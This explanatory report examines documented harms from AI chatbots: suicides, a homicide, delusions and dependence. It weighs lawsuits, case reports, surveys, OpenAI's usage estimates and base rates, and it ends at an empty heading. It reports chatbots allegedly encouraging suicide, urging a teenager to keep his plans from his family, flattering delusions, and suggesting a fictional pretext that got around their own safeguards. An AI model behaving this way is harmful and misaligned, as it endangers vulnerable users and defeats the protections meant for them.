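# Documented harms from generative AI: suicide, delusions, emotional and political manipulation, and scams

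## What counts as a documented harm, and what can each kind of evidence show?

Generative AI is software that produces text, speech, images or video on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, a program that converses in text or speech. People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, to draft letters, write code, ask about symptoms or talk through a divorce. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI use similar technology, but their makers sell the chatbot as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, relatives, clinicians, journalists and researchers have linked generative AI to suicides, delusions, emotional dependence, political deception and fraud. There is much better evidence for some of these links than for others.

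In September 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users a week, though that figure may count some people more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily, mostly to look things up or get work done. One in ten used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship, a figure that The Next Web (2026) took from Pew's data. Among Americans aged 13 to 17, 12% had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026).

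Generative AI can harm people in two ways. A product may hurt its own user, for instance by agreeing with a delusion (a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence), or a person may use it to hurt someone else, for instance by imitating a relative's voice to commit fraud. When a chatbot's own user comes to harm, the dispute is often over whether the chatbot contributed at all, since the person may already have been ill or in despair. In fraud cases, the fraudster clearly caused the loss, but it is unclear how much the AI added to what the same fraudster could have done with a telephone and a script. This is a question about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the suspected cause.

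### Hazard, incident, allegation, cause

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, proposes calling a potential danger an AI hazard and an actual harm an AI incident. A chatbot that would give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice is a hazard even if no teenager ever asks for it. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, rights, property, communities, the environment or the running of critical infrastructure.

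To say that AI use "leads to" a harm is to make a claim about cause, which is usually the hardest part to show. Much of what the press, and the incident databases that draw on it, describe as an incident is at first only an allegation, meaning a claim that nobody has yet tested. An association means that two things, such as heavy chatbot use and loneliness, occur together more often than chance would predict. Either may cause the other, or something else may cause both.

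AI use is established as a cause of a harm when there is good evidence that, without it, the harm would not have happened or would have been rarer, later or milder. It need not be the only cause, so a chatbot could be one cause of the death of a person who also had severe depression. A harm can be well documented, with reliable records of the injury and the earlier AI use, even when it is still unclear whether the AI was a cause.

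### From news reports to randomised trials

Many cases first become public through news reports. A careful report can establish that a person died or fell ill and had been using a particular chatbot. If relatives share the chat logs, it can also establish what the chatbot wrote. It cannot show how common such cases are, because the cases that reach the public differ from those that do not. Reporters hear from families who already suspect the chatbot, and editors prefer the strangest stories. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) treats press cases as neither representative of the population nor proof of cause. It adds that repeated reports have drawn the attention of clinicians and regulators, which seems to be what such reports are good for.

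Even a complete list of cases would be hard to interpret without two other numbers. The first is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs anyway. Many people who switch to a new brand of tea in November have a cold by Christmas, but so do many people who don't switch. The second is the denominator, which is the number of people among whom the cases arose. Ten complaints a month are a lot for a bus line with 200 passengers and very few for one with 200,000.

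Both matter a great deal for a product with as many users as ChatGPT. Suppose that a certain misfortune happens to one person in 10,000 each year. Among a billion users, it would happen to about 100,000 a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and newspapers could report many true stories about them. If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 10,000 more victims a year, but no single story could show whether its subject was one of them. A high base rate therefore makes individual stories weaker evidence that a product causes harm, but it doesn't show that the product is harmless.

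The number of users, which is the denominator in any rate of harm, is uncertain. According to Radar Digital, a 2025 study co-written by OpenAI researchers counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so someone who had two accounts or cleared their cookies could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. If the true number of people is smaller than the official figure, rates that outsiders calculate from that figure will make harms look rarer than they are.

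A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's version of events and quotes messages chosen by the plaintiff's lawyers. Its claims are allegations until the company has answered and a court has ruled. Unlike journalists and most researchers, a court can order a company to hand over internal emails, test results and complete chat logs, and can hear witnesses under oath. Many suits settle before any of this evidence becomes public, without a finding for either side. A verdict decides whether the company is legally responsible for a particular injury, usually on the standard of "more likely than not" in American civil cases. It does not show how often similar injuries happen to other people.

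A clinical case report describes one patient, or a handful, in detail. It can include information that reporters rarely get: earlier episodes of illness, medication, sleep, whether the symptoms or the chatbot use began first, and whether the symptoms eased once the use stopped. A good case report shows that a harm may be possible and suggests how it might happen. But it has no comparison patient, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of a week without sleep or a change of prescription. Case reports are also a selected sample, because doctors write up the patients who strike them as unusual.

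Researchers can search the medical records of thousands of patients for mentions of chatbots and calculate how common they are among everyone the clinic or health service treated. But a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient brought it up or the clinician asked, and people who never sought treatment have no notes. When a clinician writes that a chatbot seemed to make a patient worse, that is a suspicion, and counting such notes doesn't confirm it.

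Surveys reach people who have never seen a doctor or a lawyer about the matter, but their results depend heavily on who is asked and how the questions are worded. Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to chatbots for mental health, while Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found one in ten. Pew's figure is a share of all adults, about half of whom never use a chatbot, so it comes to roughly one in five users. That explains most of the gap with the 24% figure. Different samples and different wording ("mental health" versus "emotional support") may explain some of the rest. Surveys also mostly miss rare outcomes. If something happens to one adult in 100,000, a survey of 5,119 people will most likely find no cases.

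A survey taken at a single moment also cannot show which of two things came first. People who take painkillers have more headaches than people who do not, because they take the pills to treat the headaches. Chatbot use could involve the same reverse causation, since lonely or anxious people may seek chatbots out. Surveying the same people twice helps to establish the order. Diel and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the other way round. This favours reverse causation, at least for teenagers with common complaints. The study was not an experiment, though, and a third factor, such as trouble at home, could cause both the distress and the dependence.

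Company usage data are figures that a developer computes from its own users' conversations. The samples are larger than any outside researcher has, and large enough to pick up rare events. OpenAI used such data to estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, and nobody outside the company has verified that estimate. These figures depend on classifiers, programs that automatically label conversations based on the words in them, so they don't show what a person did after closing the app. The data also include no non-users for comparison, and the company decides what to publish.

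Benchmarks test models without real users. Researchers write a fixed set of test conversations (called vignettes when they describe an invented patient), give them to one or more models and score the replies, often against clinical guidelines. This is the best way to compare models under equal conditions, and it can expose a hazard before anyone is harmed. According to Diel and colleagues, such studies find that chatbots typically give adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but sometimes misjudge how severe a case is or give inconsistent or harmful answers. These results may not match actual harm, for two reasons. First, the tests usually start a fresh chat, whereas real users bring long histories and personal settings, and replies tend to get worse as a conversation goes on. Second, a bad reply may have no effect because the reader may recognise the problem and ignore it.

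Only a randomised trial deals with selection and reverse causation by design. Researchers assign people at random to, say, a month with a chatbot or a month without one, so the groups should start out alike in loneliness, illness and everything else. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the assigned condition is the likely reason. The group without the chatbot provides an estimate of what would have happened to the other group if it had not used one.

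Diel and colleagues describe a trial with 981 participants in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse psychosocial outcomes and more dependence. The second result is an association, even though it comes from a trial, because the experimenters didn't assign those participants to use the chatbot more. They may have been worse off to begin with.

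Trials tend to be short and measure average effects, and a thousand volunteers are far too few to reveal an effect on something as rare as suicide. No ethics committee would let a researcher try to induce a delusion. Political persuasion is much easier to study in trials, because a researcher can ethically try to change a volunteer's mind about a tax and explain the purpose afterwards.

### How the mental-health research divides

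The review by Diel and colleagues shows which of these methods researchers have used to study harm to mental health. It is a scoping review, which surveys what a field has studied without pooling the results into one estimate. The team searched five databases in September 2025, then checked references and ran further searches in early November. They found 3,137 records and kept 119, all on harm to mental health from chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They sorted these into five groups.

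| Group | Articles | Most common type of work | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual work | 32 | Essays, editorials, narrative reviews | 0 |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Benchmark or vignette studies (18) | 1 |
| Cognitive overreliance | 15 | Correlational studies (5) | 3 |
| Dependence | 36 | Correlational studies at one point in time (19) | 1 |
| AI psychosis | 7 | Conceptual articles (6) | 0 |

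The 119 articles thus include five experiments. Three of them concern cognitive overreliance, which means handing mental work to a chatbot at the expense of one's own memory or skill. Diel and colleagues judge the evidence for harm to be strongest there. Only one article on "AI psychosis", shorthand for psychosis linked to chatbot use and not a diagnosis, was not conceptual, and it tested models on simulated conversations without involving patients. There is thus the least evidence for some of the most serious harms. Much of the reason is that these harms are rare and researchers can't ethically induce a psychotic episode, whereas they can ask students to write an essay with and without ChatGPT.

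The 32 conceptual articles mostly list dangers. Data security comes up in 13, and false information and bias in 12 each. Nine mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, and nine mention that chatbots are unsuitable for people at risk of suicide or with severe illness. These counts reflect the writers' concerns, not how often the harms occur. The only user survey in the group on mental health support suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content.

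The review has several weaknesses. It excluded research that was mainly about benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It included preprints and did not grade the quality of any study. It is also inconsistent, because the passage on limitations reports finding no randomised controlled trials, while the section on dependence describes the 981-person study as one. The searches ended in November 2025, so the count leaves out research published later.

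## What happened in the deaths that have been linked to chatbots?

When someone dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the people closest to them often learn of the conversations only afterwards, from a phone or laptop. Much of the public record therefore comes from relatives and their lawyers. In the best-known cases, families and companies agree that the person had been using the chatbot, but disagree about how its messages affected them and whether the published extracts fairly represent the whole log.

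### Six cases, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 journalists reported the death of a Belgian man in his thirties who had spent six weeks talking to "Eliza", a character on the companion app Chai. His widow, who shared the chat logs with the journalists, said he had become extremely anxious about climate change and had found an outlet in the chatbot. In the logs, Eliza reportedly went along with his idea that AI would save the planet if he gave up his life, wrote that the two of them would live together in paradise, and asked why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die. Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was making the app safer, partly by showing a helpful text under dangerous topics. The press kept the man anonymous, so outsiders can check little of this.

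Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. He had become attached to a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleges that the attachment became romantic and sexual, that he withdrew from the people around him, and that the company sold an untested product to children without adequate safeguards. According to the suit, the chatbot asked him in their last exchange to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". PolitiFact reported that Character Technologies, which runs the app, denied the allegations. The message reads as romantic on its own, so whether it encouraged him to die depends on what he had written before it. The suit alleges that he had already expressed suicidal thoughts.

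Sophie Rottenberg, 29, had left her job as a public health policy analyst in Washington and was looking for another when she died in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided for months in "Harry", a therapist played by ChatGPT. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she felt depressed, but neither they, her best friend nor her human therapist knew that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found a log of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop. ChatGPT had recommended 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, but it is unclear whether she called or texted it. Her parents chose not to sue. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR in general terms that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, refuse harmful requests and direct people to a trusted person, a professional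 or a crisis line.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, says he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework, and was writing to it about anxiety and suicide by late autumn. It alleges that ChatGPT later discussed suicide methods with him, helped him plan, offered to draft a note and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. It also alleges that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he and his wife had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, and that they were looking for evidence of bullying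 when they got into Adam's phone.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Its lawyers wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it (Carrier Management, 2025). They said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he described asking people around him for help and being ignored. They also argued that he had broken the terms of use, according to *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* in the *Guardian* (Booth, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

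In August 2025 police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had believed that his mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. He published much of the evidence himself, in videos about chatbots that he had been posting since October 2024. They included many of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby". In these conversations ChatGPT accepted his story about the poisoning, agreed that a restaurant receipt contained hidden symbols, and put his risk of delusion at "near zero". But his troubles began before the chats, and police reports going back to 2018 describe alcohol problems and suicide threats and attempts.

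The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had built Soelberg's delusions into a world that took over his life. Two months later, OpenAI responded to the mental health lawsuits in general in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), asking people to reserve judgment because the first filings often leave out "many factors and circumstances". Soelberg's history is one such factor. The posted conversations cannot show whether he would have killed his mother if ChatGPT had disagreed with him.

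Mathias Habib, 15, of Rabieh in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His family sued in San Francisco in October. They allege that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and brought up dark existential ideas unprompted. In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. On the day he died, according to the suit, it went along with his request to schedule posts that would appear after his death.

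Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, describes Mathias as healthy, with no history of mental health issues. In the lawyers' summary, a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is the Greek philosophers' word for a life well lived, so the count proves little without the sentences around it. OpenAI seems not to have replied publicly to the Habib allegations specifically. It had introduced parental controls and alerts in response to the Raine suit before Mathias died, but it is unclear whether his family used them.

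### Four alleged failures

The families and their lawyers make four accusations, each of which needs different evidence: that the chatbots encouraged suicide, that they supplied information about it, that they discouraged users from telling their families, and that no one was alerted when a user disclosed a plan.

The most serious allegation is that chatbots encouraged suicide, and the alleged examples vary considerably. If the reported log is accurate, one chatbot asked a man why he had not yet ended his life, which is plainly encouragement. An invitation to "come home" is ambiguous. In the Habib case, the alleged encouragement is a flattering picture of how philosophers died. A reader could find the same picture in a school anthology, but the chatbot was in a continuing conversation with a boy who had just asked whether he should die. Adam Raine's lawyers mostly describe ChatGPT agreeing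 with him. For instance, when he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it allegedly replied that he did not owe them his survival. Some researchers trace such replies to sycophancy.

The charge that chatbots supplied information about suicide methods comes mainly from the Raine case. According to DW, ChatGPT described methods as long as Adam claimed he wasn't asking about himself. This contributed to his death only if the information made a difference that other sources would not have made. OpenAI says Adam also got detailed information from another AI platform and a website. If that is right, the case that ChatGPT's answers contributed to his death is considerably weaker, though that would not make the answers acceptable.

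It is harder to find a substitute for a chatbot that advises secrecy. Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning, so that someone would stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT asked him not to leave the sign out and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." A website with the same facts about suicide would not have answered him. If the exchange is complete, ChatGPT discouraged the step most likely to bring help, just after he proposed it. This seems to be the most damaging passage in the published log, though nobody can know whether he would have left the sign or whether his family would have noticed it in time.

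Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, makes the milder claim that having ChatGPT to confide in kept her daughter from opening up to people. A chatbot could have that effect just by being easier to talk to, without recommending secrecy. But Reiley told WKBW that the family "won't and can't know" whether Sophie would otherwise have been more inclined to confide in a person.

Both OpenAI and its chatbot are accused of failing to alert anyone. OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, according to the complaint as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. His father testified that the company does not call the authorities or the parents in such cases, and that he and his wife learned of the chats only by chance. People disagree less about these facts than about whether they amount to a failure, since a company that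 read and reported its users' private messages would face complaints about privacy.

Soelberg's case does not fit any of the four well. The main accusation is that ChatGPT confirmed his false beliefs about another person, who was not part of the conversation and could not correct them.

### What should a chatbot do when a user describes a plan?

In Rottenberg's case ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, which is one of the usual safety guidelines, but a phone number leaves getting care to the person least able to arrange it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that these tools do not connect people at risk to the right kind of help. In her view, someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess suicide risk who can get them into care.

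The physician Ateev Mehrotra, who co-wrote a study of chatbots' answers about suicide, similarly told Fortune (2025) that society allows people to restrict a suicidal person's liberty to help them, whereas chatbots have mostly "put it right back on the person" by naming a hotline. But a doctor who restricts a patient's liberty has usually met the patient and can be held accountable for a mistake. A chatbot has only the text, which might come from a novelist, a frightened friend or someone testing the system.

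OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 required its chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that", according to TIME. Before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI changed the guidelines to say that the chatbot should not change the subject or quit the conversation, and must not encourage self-harm. Edelson calls this a deliberate decision to put engagement ahead of safety. The newer rule is reasonable in one respect, because a person who has told nobody else and gets a flat refusal may conclude that there is nobody to tell. But a chatbot that keeps talking has many more chances to write something harmful, and GPT-4o allegedly did write harmful messages.

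Alerting someone would go further. Rottenberg's family, friend and therapist could not act on a danger they did not know about, and the only record of it was on a company's servers. But with as many users as ChatGPT has, an alert system will raise many false alarms, and some people would stop confiding if they expected a report. Rottenberg hid her thoughts from a therapist who could have intervened, and she may have told Harry because Harry could not. An automatic alert might have saved her, or expecting one might have kept her from telling anyone.

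Alerts are easier to justify for children, whose parents are already responsible for them. On the day of the Senate hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, according to WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* (2025). OpenAI has since announced a feature that lets adults name a contact for alerts in advance.

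Before overriding anyone's wishes, a chatbot could also decline to discuss methods but stay in the conversation, ask the user who they could tell tonight, help them write that message, and offer to connect them with a trained counsellor. Offering a counsellor comes closest to what Wilcox describes. That option would also have to work outside the United States, since a teenager in Lebanon can't use an American crisis line.

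### The companies' defence

In the Raine case, OpenAI claims that Adam was at risk before he used ChatGPT, had other reasons for distress, and got around the rules. Each claim has some support. His setbacks included being dropped from his school basketball team and an illness that led him to switch to online classes. The Oman Observer also describes encouraging signs, such as improving grades, nearly nightly trips to the gym with his brother, and plans to return to school.

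Adam's father testified that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal, but this does not refute OpenAI's account of earlier suicidal thoughts. Adam's mother is a therapist and did not know, and the therapist Rottenberg was seeing did not know that Rottenberg was suicidal either. For the same reason, the statement that Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it means only that nobody had recorded any.

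If everything OpenAI says about Adam's past is correct, it is more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, and harder to show that ChatGPT made the difference. But ChatGPT could still have contributed, since a death can have more than one cause, and a chatbot's answers about suicide matter most when the user is a suicidal teenager.

The claim that Adam got round the rules is mainly about blame. He sometimes told ChatGPT that he needed information for a story, and it then answered. A lawyer for the family says ChatGPT had suggested this excuse itself. "The system told him how to trick it," she told *Rolling Stone*, as quoted by NDTV. If she is right, Adam was following ChatGPT's suggestion more than deceiving it. He received the information whoever thought of the excuse, so the excuse has no bearing on whether the information contributed to his death. OpenAI has also conceded that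 its safeguards may not work as well in long conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), which means they can fail without any deception by the user.

The families' evidence also has a gap, because chat logs record what someone read and wrote but not how the reading affected them. The Raines' lawyers point out that Adam's use rose sharply, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold, after OpenAI loosened its rules in February 2025. The timing fits their theory, but it would also fit if Adam was getting worse for other reasons and therefore wrote more, and more darkly, to the chatbot he confided in. His conversations with people appear in the log only as he described them.

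Both sides also count messages in ways that favour their case. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to crisis resources or trusted people. A *Washington Post* analysis of account data from the family's lawyers found 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The two figures may measure different things. Both are small compared with 300 chats in a single day in April, though many of those chats presumably had nothing to do with self-harm. Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But that total counts messages that name a suicide hotline as well as harmful ones, and ChatGPT's replies may well have been longer than Adam's questions.

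Only the full transcripts can put such numbers in context. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed. The full transcripts would settle many arguments about what ChatGPT wrote, including whether it discouraged Adam from telling his family as consistently as the lawyers allege, but they would not show what he would have done without ChatGPT.

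### Why these cases are not a sample

A death becomes a public case only after somebody opens the dead person's account, which may be locked, and the family comes to believe that the chatbot mattered and is willing to tell strangers about it. The Raines got into their son's phone about a week after he died, and Rottenberg's log was found only because a friend asked to see her laptop. Reiley, a journalist, published her daughter's story herself, but other parents in her position may have said nothing.

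Lawyers also have good reason to select cases with a young victim, a log with shocking passages and a company that can pay. Three of the six cases involve boys aged 14 to 16, but this does not show at what age chatbot users are most at risk. The published logs are likely to contain terrible replies, because a family would have little to sue over if the replies were all patient and sensible. Court files also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

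Some deaths may also be missing from the record because nobody thought to look at the chats. The Raines searched their son's phone for signs of bullying because ChatGPT had not occurred to them. After the publicity about such cases, a family bereaved today might well check the chatbot first. Mathias Habib's father is the first plaintiff from the Middle East in a group of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, some of them over harms other than death. The lack of earlier plaintiffs from the region probably reflects where American lawyers find clients more than where chatbots are dangerous.

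## Do chatbots raise the risk of suicide?

Nobody yet knows whether chatbots have raised the number of suicides, lowered it or made no difference. The deaths that families have made public are a small, selected group, so they can't settle the question. The most often quoted figures, from OpenAI, show how many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not whether using it affects the number of suicides.

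### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that this meant 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment. Some people fall into more than one group, so the total could be from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

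To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a person in trouble might write, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used a system to flag real conversations that seemed to fit them. It calls the result an initial analysis and warns that the estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. It acknowledges that a system sensitive enough to catch most suicidal users will also flag some who are not suicidal.

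It is easy to underestimate how much those false alarms matter. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of the users who really are planning suicide and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are planning suicide, a million users would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning suicide | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not planning suicide | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
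| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. In general, let *p* be the share of users who are planning suicide, *s* the share of those users that the detector catches, and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false flags than correct ones.

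The imaginary detector would flag 1.1% of all users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI's published figure is only 0.15%, so either its system makes far fewer false alarms or the company corrected for them. Even a much lower false-alarm rate could distort the figure. If 0.15% is the share of users whom the system flagged, and the system wrongly flags one user in a thousand, then about two thirds of the flags are wrong and the true share is nearer 0.06%. OpenAI did not give its error rates with the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off the figure is. It could also be too low, since some people only hint at what they are planning and others never mention it to a chatbot.

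The estimate also covers only a single week. Over a year, the share of users affected would be 0.15% if the same people were counted every week, and 7.8% if each week's people were entirely new. The true share is presumably somewhere between, which makes it hard to compare ChatGPT's users with anyone else. Platformer quotes a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. But that figure covers a full year and one age group, and it counts thoughts, which are more common than plans.

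Even if OpenAI's estimates were perfectly accurate, they would only measure how many people express distress to ChatGPT. They don't show whether the chatbot contributed to that distress, how these users fared afterwards, or how they would have fared without the chatbot.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of how many users are suicidal. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users and new ways of testing long conversations, but gave no new figure for suicidal users. In October 2026 it released its first report on teenagers' use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is reassuring about typical teenagers, but we can't learn much from it about the few who use ChatGPT as heavily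 as Adam Raine allegedly did.

If OpenAI publishes a new percentage and it is lower, the fall will be hard to interpret. Fewer users may have been in danger, the company may have changed its definitions, or people in distress may have moved to another chatbot.

### How many users would die anyway?

In 2021, 8.9 of every 100,000 people worldwide died by suicide (UN News, 2025), a total that the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates at 727,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 died by suicide at the global rate, about 71,000 of them would die that way in a year, or roughly 1,400 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. For the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, the figure would be about 2,000 a week.

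This is only a rough estimate, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. Few of them are small children, for example, and some countries have many more users than others. According to UN News, regional suicide rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 people a year in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. Applied to 800 million people, those rates give between about 600 and 1,800 deaths a week, so the true number is very probably in the hundreds or thousands.

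A count of deaths among users therefore can't show on its own whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. A newspaper could report a different ChatGPT user's suicide every day for a year and cover less than 1% of those that would have happened anyway. The small number of deaths that have reached the courts doesn't show that chatbots are safe, either. If chatbots raised the risk among 800 million people by 5%, about 3,500 more of them would die by suicide each year. These deaths would be spread over many countries, and most of the families would have no reason to suspect a chatbot. A 5% reduction in risk would prevent about as many deaths and would also go unnoticed.

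A flagged conversation is a poor predictor of suicide. Even if all 1,400 people who died in a week had told ChatGPT about their plans that week, they would be about one in 860 of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate. Most people who talk about suicide, to a chatbot or to anyone else, do not die by it, though they may still badly need help.

### Teenagers who say a chatbot encouraged them

Researchers can ask users about harm directly instead of inferring it from conversations. For a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Adolescence*, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, criminologists who study cyberbullying, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful experience with chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of research on teenagers (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), reports that 14.7% of those surveyed said a chatbot had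 encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

It is not entirely clear what these figures are percentages of. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots*, a press release from Hinduja's employer, says 60.2% of the teenagers had used a chatbot. It describes the 47.1% who reported at least one of the 13 harms as a share of users in one place and as a share of all the teenagers surveyed in another. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, takes it as a share of users, which is more plausible because otherwise nearly four in five users would have had a harmful experience. If the 14.7% is also a share of users, it comes to about 300 teenagers, or roughly 9% of the whole sample.

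The survey was nationally representative and is one of the largest on the subject. But the researchers relied on the teenagers' own accounts and did not check them against chat logs. One teenager may have said yes because a chatbot urged self-harm in earnest, another because a character in a horror story did so, and a third because a chatbot failed to object to something the teenager suggested. The answers also don't show whether anyone acted on the encouragement, or would have had the same thoughts without it.

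In Hinduja and Patchin's sample, 49.2% of chatbot users, or about 30% of all the teenagers, had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support. The Pew Research Center found only 12% in the same age group. This gap may be partly due to different wording, but it is also a reason to be cautious about Hinduja and Patchin's results, because it suggests that they either reached unusually heavy chatbot users or asked questions to which teenagers readily say yes.

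The pattern of answers is also a little odd. Thirteen-year-olds reported more harm than older teenagers in many categories, boys more than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more than others. The researchers call the last result counterintuitive, since earlier work found that LGBTQ+ teenagers face more risk online. Some respondents, perhaps especially younger boys, may have given shocking answers for fun, a familiar problem in surveys of adolescents. Many would have had to do so to produce the 14.7% figure, though, so many of these teenagers probably did see something disturbing. The survey is a good reason to look at real conversations, but it is poor evidence of how often chatbots encourage self-harm.

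### Who turns to chatbots, and why it matters

People at risk of suicide may be more likely than others to turn to chatbots. In a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, many of the heaviest users had been through bullying or violence at home, or had parents who put them down, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. These experiences could all raise the risk of suicide regardless of chatbot use. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

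A chatbot could still plausibly raise the risk of suicide. Nagata and colleagues describe a recent attempt to apply the interpersonal theory of suicide to generative AI. According to the theory, people come to want to die when they feel that they belong nowhere and are a burden to others, and they are more likely to act on that wish once they have lost some of their fear of death. A chatbot might deepen a person's isolation by taking the place of friends, and it might make them less inclined to ask other people for help. Repeated talk about suicide might also make it seem normal.

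But the theory could equally predict that chatbots help. Someone who feels that they belong nowhere might feel a little less alone after a conversation, and some adults who use companion apps say the apps make them less lonely because they feel heard. A lot probably depends on what the chatbot replaces. Talking to it at two in the morning may do a teenager some good, or at least no harm, if they would otherwise lie awake, but it could be disastrous if they would otherwise have woken a parent.

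### Could chatbots prevent suicides?

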